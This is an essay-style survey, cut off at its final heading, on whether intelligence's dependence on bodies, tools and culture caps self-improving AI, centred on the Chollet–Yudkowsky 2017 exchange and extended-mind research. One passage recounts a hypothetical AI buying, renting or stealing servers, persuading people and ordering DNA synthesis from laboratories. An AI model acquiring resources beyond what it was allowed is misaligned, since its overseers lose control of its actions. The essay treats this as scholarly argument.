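# Situated and culturally embedded intelligence as a limit on self-improving AI

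## The claim and what it would have to show

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence that would begin once machines could design better machines. Some sceptics reject the idea because of their view of intelligence. Their argument, the context argument, is that people think with bodies, tools, languages, institutions and knowledge left by earlier generations, so a machine that worked only on itself would soon be held back by the limits of everything around it. The evidence for this argument comes mostly from cognitive science and anthropology, but it is used to dispute a forecast about machines.

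### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted this forecast in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

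Much of Good's argument depends on the word "better". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as numbered premises and identified the one most open to attack as the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If that thesis is false, a 10% gain in one generation might yield only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Machines could then keep improving themselves forever without ever getting more than about 21% above their starting point.

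In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, treated this as a question about returns on investment. He illustrated it with the first nuclear pile to go critical, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from short-lived fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same factor of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but the example helps distinguish how much each round of a feedback loop adds from how long a round takes.

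The length of a round of self-improvement is its *generation time*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that capability cannot approach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. A sceptic who appeals to context could therefore be claiming that the surroundings reduce the gains from each round or that they make the rounds longer. Longer rounds would slow self-improvement, but only shrinking gains would make it stall.

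### Self-bootstrapping

Self-bootstrapping means a system raising its own capability mainly by its own work, with little new input from outside. Recursive self-improvement is the more common term, and a broader one. Ord uses it to include even cases where humans still do almost all the work of building the next system.

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) described the purest case, in which a closed system with no inputs or outputs contains an agent whose actions shape what it learns from next. An outside observer scores the agent, but the scores never enter the system. Schaul argued that such an agent can master any desired capability if three conditions hold: the feedback inside the system is informative enough and tracks what the observer cares about, the agent's experience is broad enough, and the agent has enough capacity and resources. His standard example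 is *self-play*, in which a system learns from games or tasks against copies of itself. The game supplies unlimited experience, and the result of each round supplies the feedback.

Self-improvement in practice is rarely that pure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that nearly all of them study bounded self-refinement, where an automatic signal guides the improvement and people audit the outcome. Even the strong version can depend on the outside world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a process as autonomous self-improvement when AI systems do much of the work with limited human direction. Its definition allows the systems to use human infrastructure and resources, provided one specifies where humans are involved and how much they do.

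A system that needs no human labour may still depend on something outside itself. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes this distinction by treating a loop as closed to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. A chess program that learns from its own games uses no human data, but the rules of chess determine who won, which gives it an independent signal. So the absence of human labour does not show whether a system is bootstrapping itself or still relying on its context.

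### The argument in steps

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning library, gave the context argument its best-known form in a 2017 essay, which Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Stripped down, the argument runs:

1. **Dependence.** How intelligently a system can act depends on its context: its body, surroundings, tools, culture and institutions.
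2. **Limit.** One system, by its own work, can neither supply that context nor get far ahead of it.
3. **Stall.** Therefore one system's self-improvement stalls near the level of its surroundings.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold, and several of the words in them are elastic.

"One system" is the hardest of these terms to pin down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws its boundary around a whole AI research operation, which may include human researchers. Yudkowsky writes of an "agency" rather than an agent to include well-coordinated groups. The wider the boundary, the more of the context it includes and the less the limit premise rules out. If it encloses all of civilisation, the system depends on nothing outside itself except nature.

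This also means someone can accept the stall and still expect a different kind of explosion. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of "a single, titanic mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence" and hold that human intelligence is already collective. They still predict an intelligence explosion, among very many humans and AI agents working together.

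"Near" carries nearly as much. Almost everyone agrees that physics sets a ceiling somewhere, and a ceiling by itself tells us very little. Ord's paper has a simple way to see this. Let *A* be a system's capability and *k* its rate of growth, and suppose that growth follows the logistic equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*

While *A* is small the last term hardly matters, and the curve looks exponential. As *A* approaches *K*, growth fades to nothing. If we read *K* as the level that the surroundings can support, the context argument becomes a claim about the size of *K*. Ord points out that a plateau might lie many orders of magnitude above the start, in which case the explosive stretch would still be what people noticed. A defender of the context argument has to show that *K* is low, somewhere around what human civilisation can already do, and that one system cannot raise it much through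 its own efforts. (*K* may well rise for other reasons, as civilisation changes. The argument allows for that.)

*Against the singularity hypothesis* notes that any such hypothesis has to name a quantity, claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and claim that the growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Some sceptics would deny that intelligence is a single thing that can grow. Chalmers argued that an explosion doesn't require it to be. It requires only some capacity whose increase brings an at least proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that same capacity, plus a link between that capacity and abilities we care about. Programming skill might be such a capacity, and some kind of reasoning might be one of those abilities. A defender of the context argument therefore has to show more than that intelligence in general depends on context. They have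 to show that this dependence limits the capacity driving self-improvement, or its link to other abilities.

### How strong is "depends"?

A surgeon who trained for years under older surgeons would never have learned to operate without them. During an operation, she would do far worse without her instruments, scans and an anaesthetist. Some philosophers would go further and count the instruments as part of her skill, in which case it is a mistake to look for that skill in her head.

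The claim that intelligence depends on context has three versions, which differ in strength. Context may be needed for intelligence to develop, it may causally assist performance once the intelligence is there, or it may be part of the intelligence. *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?* (de Jaegher, di Paolo and Gallagher, 2010) draws a distinction close to this one, separating contextual, enabling and constitutive roles for social interaction. Roughly, a contextual factor makes a difference to some mental feat, an enabling factor is necessary for it to happen, and a constitutive factor is part of the feat. Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, objects that the taxonomy does not keep its categories clearly apart.

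Three terms from cognitive science are relevant here. *Situated cognition* is the view that the concrete situation in which thinking happens shapes the thinking and helps carry it out. The *extended mind* is the thesis that tools such as notebooks can be literal parts of a person's mind, which is the "part of" claim applied to individuals. *Distributed cognition* is the study of problem-solving as the work of a whole system of people and instruments, such as an operating team and its equipment.

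None of this shows that the surgeon's skill has a limit. Her teachers made her skill possible, but that doesn't mean she can't surpass them. Surgeons sometimes do, and surgery could not have improved otherwise. Because she relies on instruments, better instruments would make her better, and she may be the person who designs them. On the strongest version of the claim, the instruments are part of her skill, so she improves her own skill when she redesigns a clamp. Nobody has yet shown that the surgeon and her instruments, taken together, must stop improving.

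The argument for a ceiling also needs the limit premise, that she cannot, by her own work, acquire or make the surroundings a much better surgeon would need. This may be true of her, since she cannot invent anaesthesia, train a nursing staff and build a hospital in one career. But it is a separate claim, and evidence that context matters to surgery does not establish it.

The kind of obstacle the sceptic has found depends on how strongly intelligence relies on context. Chalmers claimed only that superintelligence will follow "absent defeaters", where a defeater is something that stops a system from exercising a capacity it has. If context merely assists intelligence, a machine in poor surroundings has the capacity but can't exercise it, like a surgeon without a scalpel. Chalmers's argument would then still hold, but the superintelligence it forecasts would not follow. If context is part of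 intelligence, the isolated machine never had the capacity, and the proportionality thesis itself is in doubt. Chalmers admitted in a footnote that the line between these cases is blurry, and gave resource limits as an example that could fall on either side.

### Three things that "context" can mean

The word "context" can also mean inherited knowledge, feedback from the world, or the physical and institutional means of acting. The surgeon has textbooks and older colleagues, finds out whether her patients recover, and has an operating theatre, a blood bank and a licence. An AI system might have plenty of one kind of context and little of another, so a reply to the claim that it lacks one kind may not answer the claim that it lacks another.

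**Inherited knowledge.** Anthropologists use the term *cumulative culture* for knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Evans and colleagues borrow the psychologist Michael Tomasello's image of a ratchet, since each generation can add to the stock without anyone having to reconstruct the whole. Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, who study cultural evolution, call a population whose connected members produce innovations together a *collective brain*. The obvious reply is that a machine can copy the stock, and large language models already learn from an enormous written record. To answer this, a sceptic has to say what the copy leaves out. It might leave out *tacit knowledge*, which its holders cannot fully put into words. It might also lack something the population provides, since having the accumulated knowledge may not be enough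 to add to it as fast as a whole society does.

**Feedback from the world.** A system that tries something new can't find out whether it worked by copying the existing record, because the answer isn't there yet. Someone who thinks AI can still improve itself has to argue that a system can generate its own feedback, or at least get it easily. This often requires a *verifier*, which is a test, program or measurement that shows whether an attempt succeeded. Schaul sketches an agent that writes mathematical proofs and receives a reward each time a proof-checking program accepts a new one. The agent collects reusable lemmas and, in his story, eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. He adds that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty because proofs can be checked so reliably.

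Existing systems depend heavily on that kind of reliability. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) examined 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% are guided by a closed target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The dispute is about cases without such a target, especially those where the evaluator itself may need to improve, a problem described in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*.

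**Means of acting.** A system can know everything in the library and have a good test for every idea, yet still lack the machines, materials, money or permission to carry an idea out. For current AI, some of these means are physical and others are software, such as the *harness*, which gives a model tools, memory and instructions. When a model rewrites its own harness, it is unclear whether it has improved itself or its surroundings, as with the surgeon's clamp. The reply in this case is that a capable system can buy, rent or steal what it lacks, persuade people to provide it, or rely for a while on improvements that need no new equipment. Yudkowsky's scenario includes both approaches. His imagined AI first rewrites its own code or acquires more servers, without needing new chip factories, and later emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which advertised a 72-hour turnaround.

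Whether that reply works is partly an economic question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines an explosion in software alone, with AI systems doing the research. It argues that the objection from scarce computing power depends crucially on computing power and research labour being gross complements, so that much more of one adds little without more of the other. If a large supply of skilled labour can substitute for missing hardware, by finding experiments that need less of it, then the shortage slows progress but sets no firm limit.

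## The 2017 exchange between Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet was a software engineer at Google when he published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in late 2017. He had released Keras in March 2015, when by his estimate fewer than 10,000 people worked on deep learning. Yudkowsky had been writing about self-improving machines since at least 1998, when he coined the term "seed AI" for the machine that would set off an intelligence explosion.

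MIRI published Yudkowsky's reply in December 2017. He went through Chollet's essay passage by passage, judging only whether its arguments were valid, and did not try to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. So even if all his objections succeed, an explosion might still be impossible for some reason Chollet never gave.

### Chollet's chain of claims

Chollet began by rejecting the idea of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that someone could make arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation. In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *François Chollet*, he said this idea treats intelligence as something you can consider in isolation, like the height of a building. He thinks intelligence emerges from the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment, and that you can't really define it without all three.

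Chollet's second claim is that there is no general intelligence. He gave a mathematical reason, the "no free lunch" theorem, and an empirical one, that every intelligent system we know is specialized. Go programs are specialized for playing Go, octopuses for being octopuses, and humans for being human.

Chollet argued that a mind is closely fitted to its body and surroundings, so tuning the brain alone won't make it much more intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt won't raise a factory's output. He thought our surroundings already limit us, since people with very high IQs rarely achieve proportionately great things. He also argued that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science, and that children who grow up without human culture never develop it.

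Chollet argues that no individual human has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. Civilisation as a whole may eventually do so, but he expects the resulting AI to be no more able than an individual human to do the same alone. It would be one more contributor to civilisation, which would keep improving itself at the same roughly linear pace as before.

Most of this supports the dependence premise. Only the claim about designing a greater mind and, to a lesser extent, the claim about bottlenecks support the limit premise.

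Yudkowsky quickly conceded that intelligence depends on an environment. He knew of no major technical writer on the subject, including himself and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had said that problem-solving can happen independently of one. But he argued that some minds work well in a very wide range of environments. People can function on the Moon, where no human ancestor ever lived, because it shares enough regularities with the Earth for past experience to remain a guide. Their remaining disagreement was about how general an intelligence can be.

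### No free lunch

Chollet wrote that we know "for a fact" that there is no general intelligence, because under the no free lunch theorem no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems.

There are several such theorems. David Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, reviewed the ones about learning from examples, which he had helped to establish. A learner sees *m* examples of an unknown rule *f* that assigns an output to every input. It must then predict the outputs for inputs it hasn't seen, and only those predictions count towards its error *C*. For a broad class of ways to measure error, the sum

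∑<sub>*f*</sub> P(*C* | *f*, *m*)

over every possible rule *f* is the same for all learning algorithms. Whatever one learner gains over another on some rules, it loses on the rest.

Suppose, for example, that someone has seen two coin flips, both heads, and has to predict the third. Two sequences fit what she has seen, HHH and HHT. If they are equally likely, either guess will be right half the time. More data doesn't help, because after a thousand heads the two possible continuations are still equally likely.

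Yudkowsky used coins as well. His example was Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting a coin that may be biased. The rule assumes that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the odds on the next flip are

heads : tails = *M* + 1 : *N* + 1

so the probability of heads is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). Before any flips, that is 1/2. After four heads and no tails, the probability of tails is 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the probability of heads is about 2/3.

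The theorem applies to Laplace's rule too. Four flips have 16 possible sequences, so each has a probability of 1/16 if all are equally likely. Under Laplace's assumption, HHHH has a probability of 1/5 and HTHT only 1/30. The rule therefore does better on lopsided sequences and worse on balanced ones. If the world produced every sequence equally often, the gains and losses would cancel out.

In the real world, all sequences are plainly not equally likely. A coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row is very likely to land heads again, but someone who started out thinking all sequences equally likely could never learn this. Yudkowsky accepted that the no free lunch theorem is true, but objected that its average gives as much weight to patternless worlds as to ones like ours. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) similarly says that no learner is best if we average over all possible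 inputs, but that the problems we care about have a lot of structure. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says it is absurd, in real situations, to assume that any observation is equally possible at any point.

Once we stop averaging over everything, we can rank learners by how many realistic environments they can handle. Yudkowsky sketched such a ranking:

- A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is perfect for one particular coin and can't adapt to any other.
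- Laplace's rule gets close to 0.73 on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can learn any other bias too.
- A person can also spot HTTHTTHTT as a repeating pattern, where Laplace's rule would settle on a one-in-three chance of heads forever.
- Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that favours whatever sequences the shortest computer programs can generate, would learn any pattern with a short enough description. No real computer can run it.

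So "general" is a matter of degree. Chollet seems to agree, at least in conversation. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that all intelligence is specialised but that all intelligent systems have "some degree of generality". In a second interview on the podcast, he discussed his paper on defining and measuring general intelligence in machines, which suggests he thinks there is some to measure.

Wolpert would not fully accept the argument from Yudkowsky's side. He says that knowing the real world isn't uniform doesn't tell us which learner to use. If we average over all the ways a world could be non-uniform, every learner again performs equally well. Anyone who prefers one learner has to say which regularities they expect.

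Yudkowsky's ranking assumes that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows mathematically that there is a free lunch under a prior favouring simplicity, although the algorithms it finds that do well on every structured problem are computable only in the limit. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) adds that it doesn't matter if a learner fails disastrously on problems it never encounters.

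Laplace's rule also has a problem, because its assumption that every frequency of heads is equally likely isn't a neutral starting point. Wolpert was criticising the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who had defended a prior with the same assumption. Statistical physics instead assumes that all patterns are equally likely, which makes a near-even split almost certain in a large system, and Wolpert says that thousands of experiments support this assumption. I don't think this weakens the coin example much, because anyone who applies Laplace's rule to a fair coin soon expects heads about half the time anyway.

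Chollet is right only that every learner carries assumptions and has blind spots. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) states, without averaging over tasks, that for every learner there are tasks on which it fails and some other learner succeeds. A perfectly general intelligence is therefore impossible.

An intelligence explosion doesn't need a fully general problem-solver. The "no free lunch" theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so it can't show that machines will never be more general than people. It also doesn't rule out a narrow explosion, since designing AI systems is itself a specialised problem. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong thread about the essay, argued that by Chollet's standard a self-improving AI would be highly specialised in being a self-improving AI.

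Defenders of the context argument can still point out that assumptions have to come from somewhere. Humans get theirs from evolution, culture and experience, and a machine needs some source too. Yudkowsky accepted that getting from a broad starting point to a specific problem takes some experience, but he denied that it must take a lot. No theorem establishes how much is needed.

### Is the environment the bottleneck?

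Chollet claimed that the environment limits human intelligence today and that brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. To explain why, he argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that improving one part of a system with many interdependent parts turns another part into the bottleneck. He imagined a device that measures its own acceleration and responds by accelerating harder. In air, it would still reach a top speed because friction increases with speed.

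Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment in which AI researchers could think a thousand times faster in a virtual world where they had computers but couldn't run new physics or biology experiments. They would have to run smaller AI experiments, so progress might speed up by a factor of 50 instead of 1,000. He also guessed that if today's researchers got computers a thousand times faster, progress would speed up at most fivefold.

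Yudkowsky's numbers are guesses, but he and Chollet largely agree that bottlenecks exist. Yudkowsky assumes that they cancel 95% of the extra thinking speed, and the remaining 5% would still fit fifty years of AI research into one. Chollet's argument requires bottlenecks tight enough to leave almost nothing, and the conveyor belt analogy doesn't show that they are. A LessWrong commenter wrote that, by the same logic, a faster processor would do nothing for a computer until someone also upgraded its keyboard and mouse.

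Yudkowsky responded similarly to the claim about civilisation. He agreed that people keep much of their intelligence in books and machines, but said that they have slow access to it and that every newborn has to start from scratch. He asked why these limits should slow down an AI that can copy its knowledge and has a fast, continuous connection to its own tools.

That is a good question about stored knowledge, but it doesn't cover the laboratories, factories and people that a civilisation also provides. Yudkowsky's answer on these was more speculative. He suggested that an AI that could work out how to make a protein fold into any desired shape could build its own molecular machinery and would no longer need most of what the human economy produces.

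### Has a mind ever designed a greater one?

Chollet argued that one person can't design an intelligence greater than their own in a single lifetime, because if it were possible, one of the billions of people who have lived would already have done it.

Chollet describes the record correctly, but it is weaker evidence than he thought. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread objected that this reasoning counts against ever solving any unsolved problem. By 1900, billions of people had lived without building a working aeroplane, and the Wright brothers flew one three years later. The billions of lives Chollet cites also weren't billions of attempts, because hardly anyone had tried to build a mind, and nobody had an electronic computer to use before the 1940s.

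Chollet could reply that this supports his point, because those people failed for lack of the right surroundings. But then their failures show only what minds can't do in poor surroundings. An AI whose makers already know how to build AI would start in much better ones.

Chollet nevertheless applied the limit to machines. He wrote that the superhuman AIs of the future could develop AI greater than themselves "no more than any of us can." Yudkowsky objected that building an AI takes a certain number of people, amount of time and set of tools when human brains do the work, and that natural selection never adapted those brains for the task. He argued that a machine with more hardware, higher speed and a special talent for programming might need much less help.

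He then looked for a general rule that would justify Chollet's inference. The rule would have to be something like this: if human civilisation has put a lot of effort into a problem, no single agency can get significantly further on its own. Chess refutes it. People had studied the game for centuries when Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. (AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, was Yudkowsky's more recent example.)

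Deep Blue is only a partial answer to Chollet. A team of IBM engineers designed its hardware and software, drawing on grandmasters' knowledge. Chollet expects civilisation to create superhuman AI, so a superhuman chess computer built by a team fits his view. The engineers also made every improvement to Deep Blue, which could not have built a better chess computer itself. It shows that people can build a machine that surpasses them at a task, but not that the machine can then take over the work of building better ones.

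Without the general rule, Chollet needs a reason specific to AI design, and Yudkowsky asked him for one. A defender could argue that chess results can be checked reliably, while an AI designer may need slow, expensive trials to find out whether a new system is better. That is a serious reason to expect difficulty, but it would hold back a large team as well as a single mind.

Yudkowsky also used Kasparov as an example of one person beating a crowd. In 1999 Kasparov won a single game against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human brains often combine inefficiently, presumably because speech connects them so slowly. The game is a good reason not to assume that bigger groups always think better. But it doesn't show that Kasparov could have done without chess culture, since he had learned from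 the same tradition as his opponents.

### Is progress linear?

Chollet uses science as his model of a self-improving system, since it produces computers and other tools that speed up science. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that science consumes exponentially growing resources while its output grows only linearly. As evidence he cited work by Michael Nielsen, who had experts rate the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. According to Chollet, the ratings were nearly flat over time in physics, biology and medicine.

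In his essay, Chollet denied that any complex real-world system can keep growing by a constant multiple. Yudkowsky replied that "a single glance at world GDP" refutes this. He broadly agreed with Chollet that science had not been speeding up in recent history, but he blamed human bureaucracies and didn't expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble.

Chollet's explanation for linear scientific progress is compatible with more acceleration than he expects. He suggested that the research community expects linear progress and adjusts its spending to maintain it. If he is right, the pace depends partly on how many researchers society is willing to pay for, and cheap artificial researchers could increase that number. He also thinks that discoveries and coordination both get harder as a field grows, and these obstacles would remain.

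### Aaronson and Barak

Two theoretical computer scientists outside the dispute also responded to the essay. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Quickies*, a blog post from around the start of December 2017, that the essay had "profoundly annoyed" him. He called the no free lunch theorem trivial and thought that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He found some valuable critiques in the essay, without saying which, but thought it came nowhere near computer science's standard for proving the impossibility claimed in its title.

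Aaronson was equally unimpressed by certainty on the other side, and named the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an example. His own view had shifted over the previous decade because known methods had worked far better with faster computers and more data, which had not been obvious to him beforehand. He said he didn't know how much of human cognition could be reproduced with a few more orders of magnitude in processing power.

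Chollet later told the Lex Fridman Podcast that his argument was "not like a mathematical proof of anything" and that he only wanted to question a dominant narrative. Aaronson's complaint therefore applies more to the essay's title and tone than to Chollet's later position.

Boaz Barak read the essay because of Aaronson's post and expected to dislike it, but he agreed with parts of it. Like Chollet, he thought that individuals who greatly influence history rarely do so through intelligence alone. He also expected progress to come more from using our tools and understanding to build better tools than from simulating a population of geniuses.

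Barak disagreed with Chollet about the title and the pace of science. Barak thinks that scientific progress has been accelerating because each advance helps to produce the next. He added that a simulated population of average humans would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough. He accepts much of what Chollet says about tools but draws the opposite conclusion about speed. The two views are consistent because dependence on tools limits progress only if the tools stop improving.

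The table sorts Yudkowsky's replies by kind.

| Chollet's claim | Kind of reply from Yudkowsky |
|---|---|
| No mind works apart from its surroundings | Agreement, and a denial that any major writer had said otherwise |
| There is no general intelligence | Acceptance of the theorem, but not of its relevance to a world with regularities |
| The environment is the bottleneck | A thought experiment with guessed numbers |
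| Most intelligence sits in civilisation | A challenge to say why this would slow a machine |
| No single mind can design a greater one | A counterexample to the general rule, and a request for a reason specific to AI design |
| Self-improving systems progress linearly | A counterexample from world GDP, with partial agreement about recent science |

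## Bodies, surroundings and tools as parts of thinking

Yudkowsky and Chollet agreed that no mind works apart from its surroundings, but neither said much about how a body or a tool does part of the thinking. Roboticists, anthropologists and psychologists have studied this in detail since the 1980s. Many of them argued against the view of the mind as a planner that builds a model of a scene, decides what to do and then directs the body. Researchers in *embodied cognition* study how much of that work the body does, and those in situated cognition study how much depends on the surroundings.

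### Legs, rooms and photocopiers

Around 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer built legged machines that could walk down a gentle slope without a motor driving the legs or a computer controlling them. Gravity supplied the energy, and the legs swung like pendulums. McGeer chose their lengths and weights so that each step ended in a position from which the next could begin. A conventional walking robot computes how to move every joint from moment to moment, but in McGeer's machines the shape and weight of the legs made most of that computation unnecessary.

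In 2005 Steve Collins, Andy Ruina and colleagues described robots powered by small motors instead of the slope. The most efficient one needed about as much energy as a person does, relative to its weight and the distance covered. The researchers estimated that Honda's humanoid robot Asimo needed at least ten times as much.

The saving makes the machine less versatile. A passive walker can't climb stairs or turn round, because its ability to walk depends entirely on the fit between one set of legs and one kind of slope. Somebody has to build new legs to give it a new ability.

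Rodney Brooks of MIT similarly used the surroundings to simplify a robot's control system. In the 1980s he began building robots that kept little or no internal map of the room. One layer of control stopped the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards places it could see in the distance. Each layer linked sensors fairly directly to motors. Brooks said that the world is its own best model, meaning that such a robot doesn't have to remember where a chair is because it can look again.

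That works for a chair in plain view, much less well for a chair in the next room, and not at all for something that doesn't exist yet. Designing a better AI system is mostly a problem of the last kind, so the designer needs a model of the system, in the head, on paper or in a computer.

People also rely on their immediate surroundings more than the view of people as planners suggests. For her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed pairs of people trying to use a large photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had assumed that users follow a plan, so the system inferred the plan from the few actions it could detect, such as a button press, and displayed the next instruction. The users were instead working out each step from what the machine had just done. When they misread its response, the system couldn't detect the mistake because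 it had no access to their conversation or facial expressions. Suchman concluded that people use plans as a resource and work out the details in response to the situation.

### Turning the piece to see what it is

People can also act on their surroundings to make a problem easier to solve. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, called such moves epistemic actions. A pragmatic action brings someone physically closer to a goal, whereas an epistemic action makes the thinking quicker, easier or more reliable. For example, someone who partly sorts the nuts and bolts before assembling a machine can find the right ones more easily later.

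Kirsh and Maglio looked for epistemic actions in the video game Tetris, where players have little time to waste. Shapes fall one at a time down a screen 10 squares wide and 30 high, and the player turns and shifts each one to fill complete rows. A shape drops one square every 200 milliseconds at first and every 100 milliseconds at full speed. They recorded the timing of every keystroke and compared human play with their program RoboTetris, which chooses a place for each shape before moving it. *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action* (1992), an earlier report of the work, drew on more than 30 people playing six games.

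If people played like RoboTetris, they would turn a shape with four orientations 1.5 times on average, because it arrives in a random orientation and needs between zero and three quarter-turns in the one direction the game allows. The players turned their shapes more than RoboTetris would. They occasionally turned one within 100 milliseconds, before it had fully entered the screen.

Kirsh and Maglio proposed that players turn a shape early because this brings its hidden squares into view 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. They thought it unlikely that players were just guessing early and guessing wrong, because a shape turned past its target needs one to three more turns, which can take up to 750 milliseconds, and even experts kept making the extra turns. The best evidence for their explanation is that players were more likely to turn a half-hidden shape when neither the visible part nor the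 column it fell in could identify it. When the column did identify the shape, players turned it no more often than one that was obvious from the start. Yet no player reported having noticed that shapes start in different columns.

Turning a shape on the screen also saves the effort of imagining it turned. A quarter-turn on the screen can take as little as 100 milliseconds, plus perhaps 200 to choose the button, while a mental one takes an estimated 800 to 1,200. The mental estimate is rough because it comes from a pilot test with three players, but turning the shape on the screen would still be faster even if the estimate were off by a fairly large amount.

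It is less clear that good players do more of this. In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh found that players later undo a larger proportion of their moves as they improve. Other researchers, who sampled a wider range of players, found that such moves become rarer with expertise. This disagreement is about mastery and doesn't affect the basic finding that people sometimes use the screen to do work they could have done more slowly in their heads.

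### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) built a much bolder claim on the Tetris result. They compared a player who turns shapes in her head, one who presses a button to turn them, and a future one whose brain implant turns them as fast as the button does. We would presumably count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, they argued, and the button does the same job from outside the skull. Their principle, now usually called the parity principle, is that when part of the world does something we would call cognitive if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

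Clark and Chalmers then extended this argument from mental processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. An otherwise identical Otto who had written "51st Street" by mistake would go there instead, although nothing inside his body would be different.

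Clark and Chalmers didn't want every reference book to count as part of its reader's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without it, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the entries himself after accepting them as true, though they were less sure that this was necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions. To the objection that someone could take the notebook away, they answered that Inga's memory is also unavailable when she is asleep or drunk.

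In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. They open with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerve cells, for example, drive muscles without being part of them. On their view, whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is. A cognitive process has to involve representations whose meaning doesn't depend on social convention, as the meaning of the ink in Otto's notebook does. The shapes on a Tetris screen don't represent anything, since they are the things the player has to turn. Adams and Aizawa also think the evidence shows that brains process information differently from any tool or any combination of brain and tool. They admit, though, that psychology has no established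 theory of what makes a process cognitive.

Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replied that much of the dispute came from misunderstandings. Piredda (2017) gives a fuller defence in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*. She points out that nobody claimed a notebook could think by itself. Otto's brain contributes representations of the required kind, so the process that runs through brain and notebook contains some, and Adams and Aizawa never insisted that every part must have them. She also warns against using the peculiarities of human memory as the test, since we would still call an animal's memory "memory" if it worked differently from ours.

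Piredda accepts the inference that critics call a fallacy. She holds that close coupling is the right guide to where a cognitive system ends, given some minimal idea of what counts as cognitive. Nerves and muscles, for example, make up one neuromuscular system even though neither is part of the other. This is a reasonable way to draw a system's boundary, but saying that Otto's notebook belongs to a system that thinks is a weaker claim than saying that the notebook partly constitutes his belief.

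As with the surgeon's instruments, a better notebook would help Otto whether or not it counts as part of his mind, so neither answer would establish the ceiling that the context argument claims. Chalmers himself later wrote the 2010 defence of Good's argument, apparently without seeing a conflict. Clark and Chalmers suggest that people's recent "intellectual explosion" may owe as much to language, as a way of extending thought, as to any separate change in the brain. If so, this would fit Chollet's view that much of the gain comes from outside the skull, but it would also be an example of better surroundings producing a very large gain.

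### A human brain in an octopus

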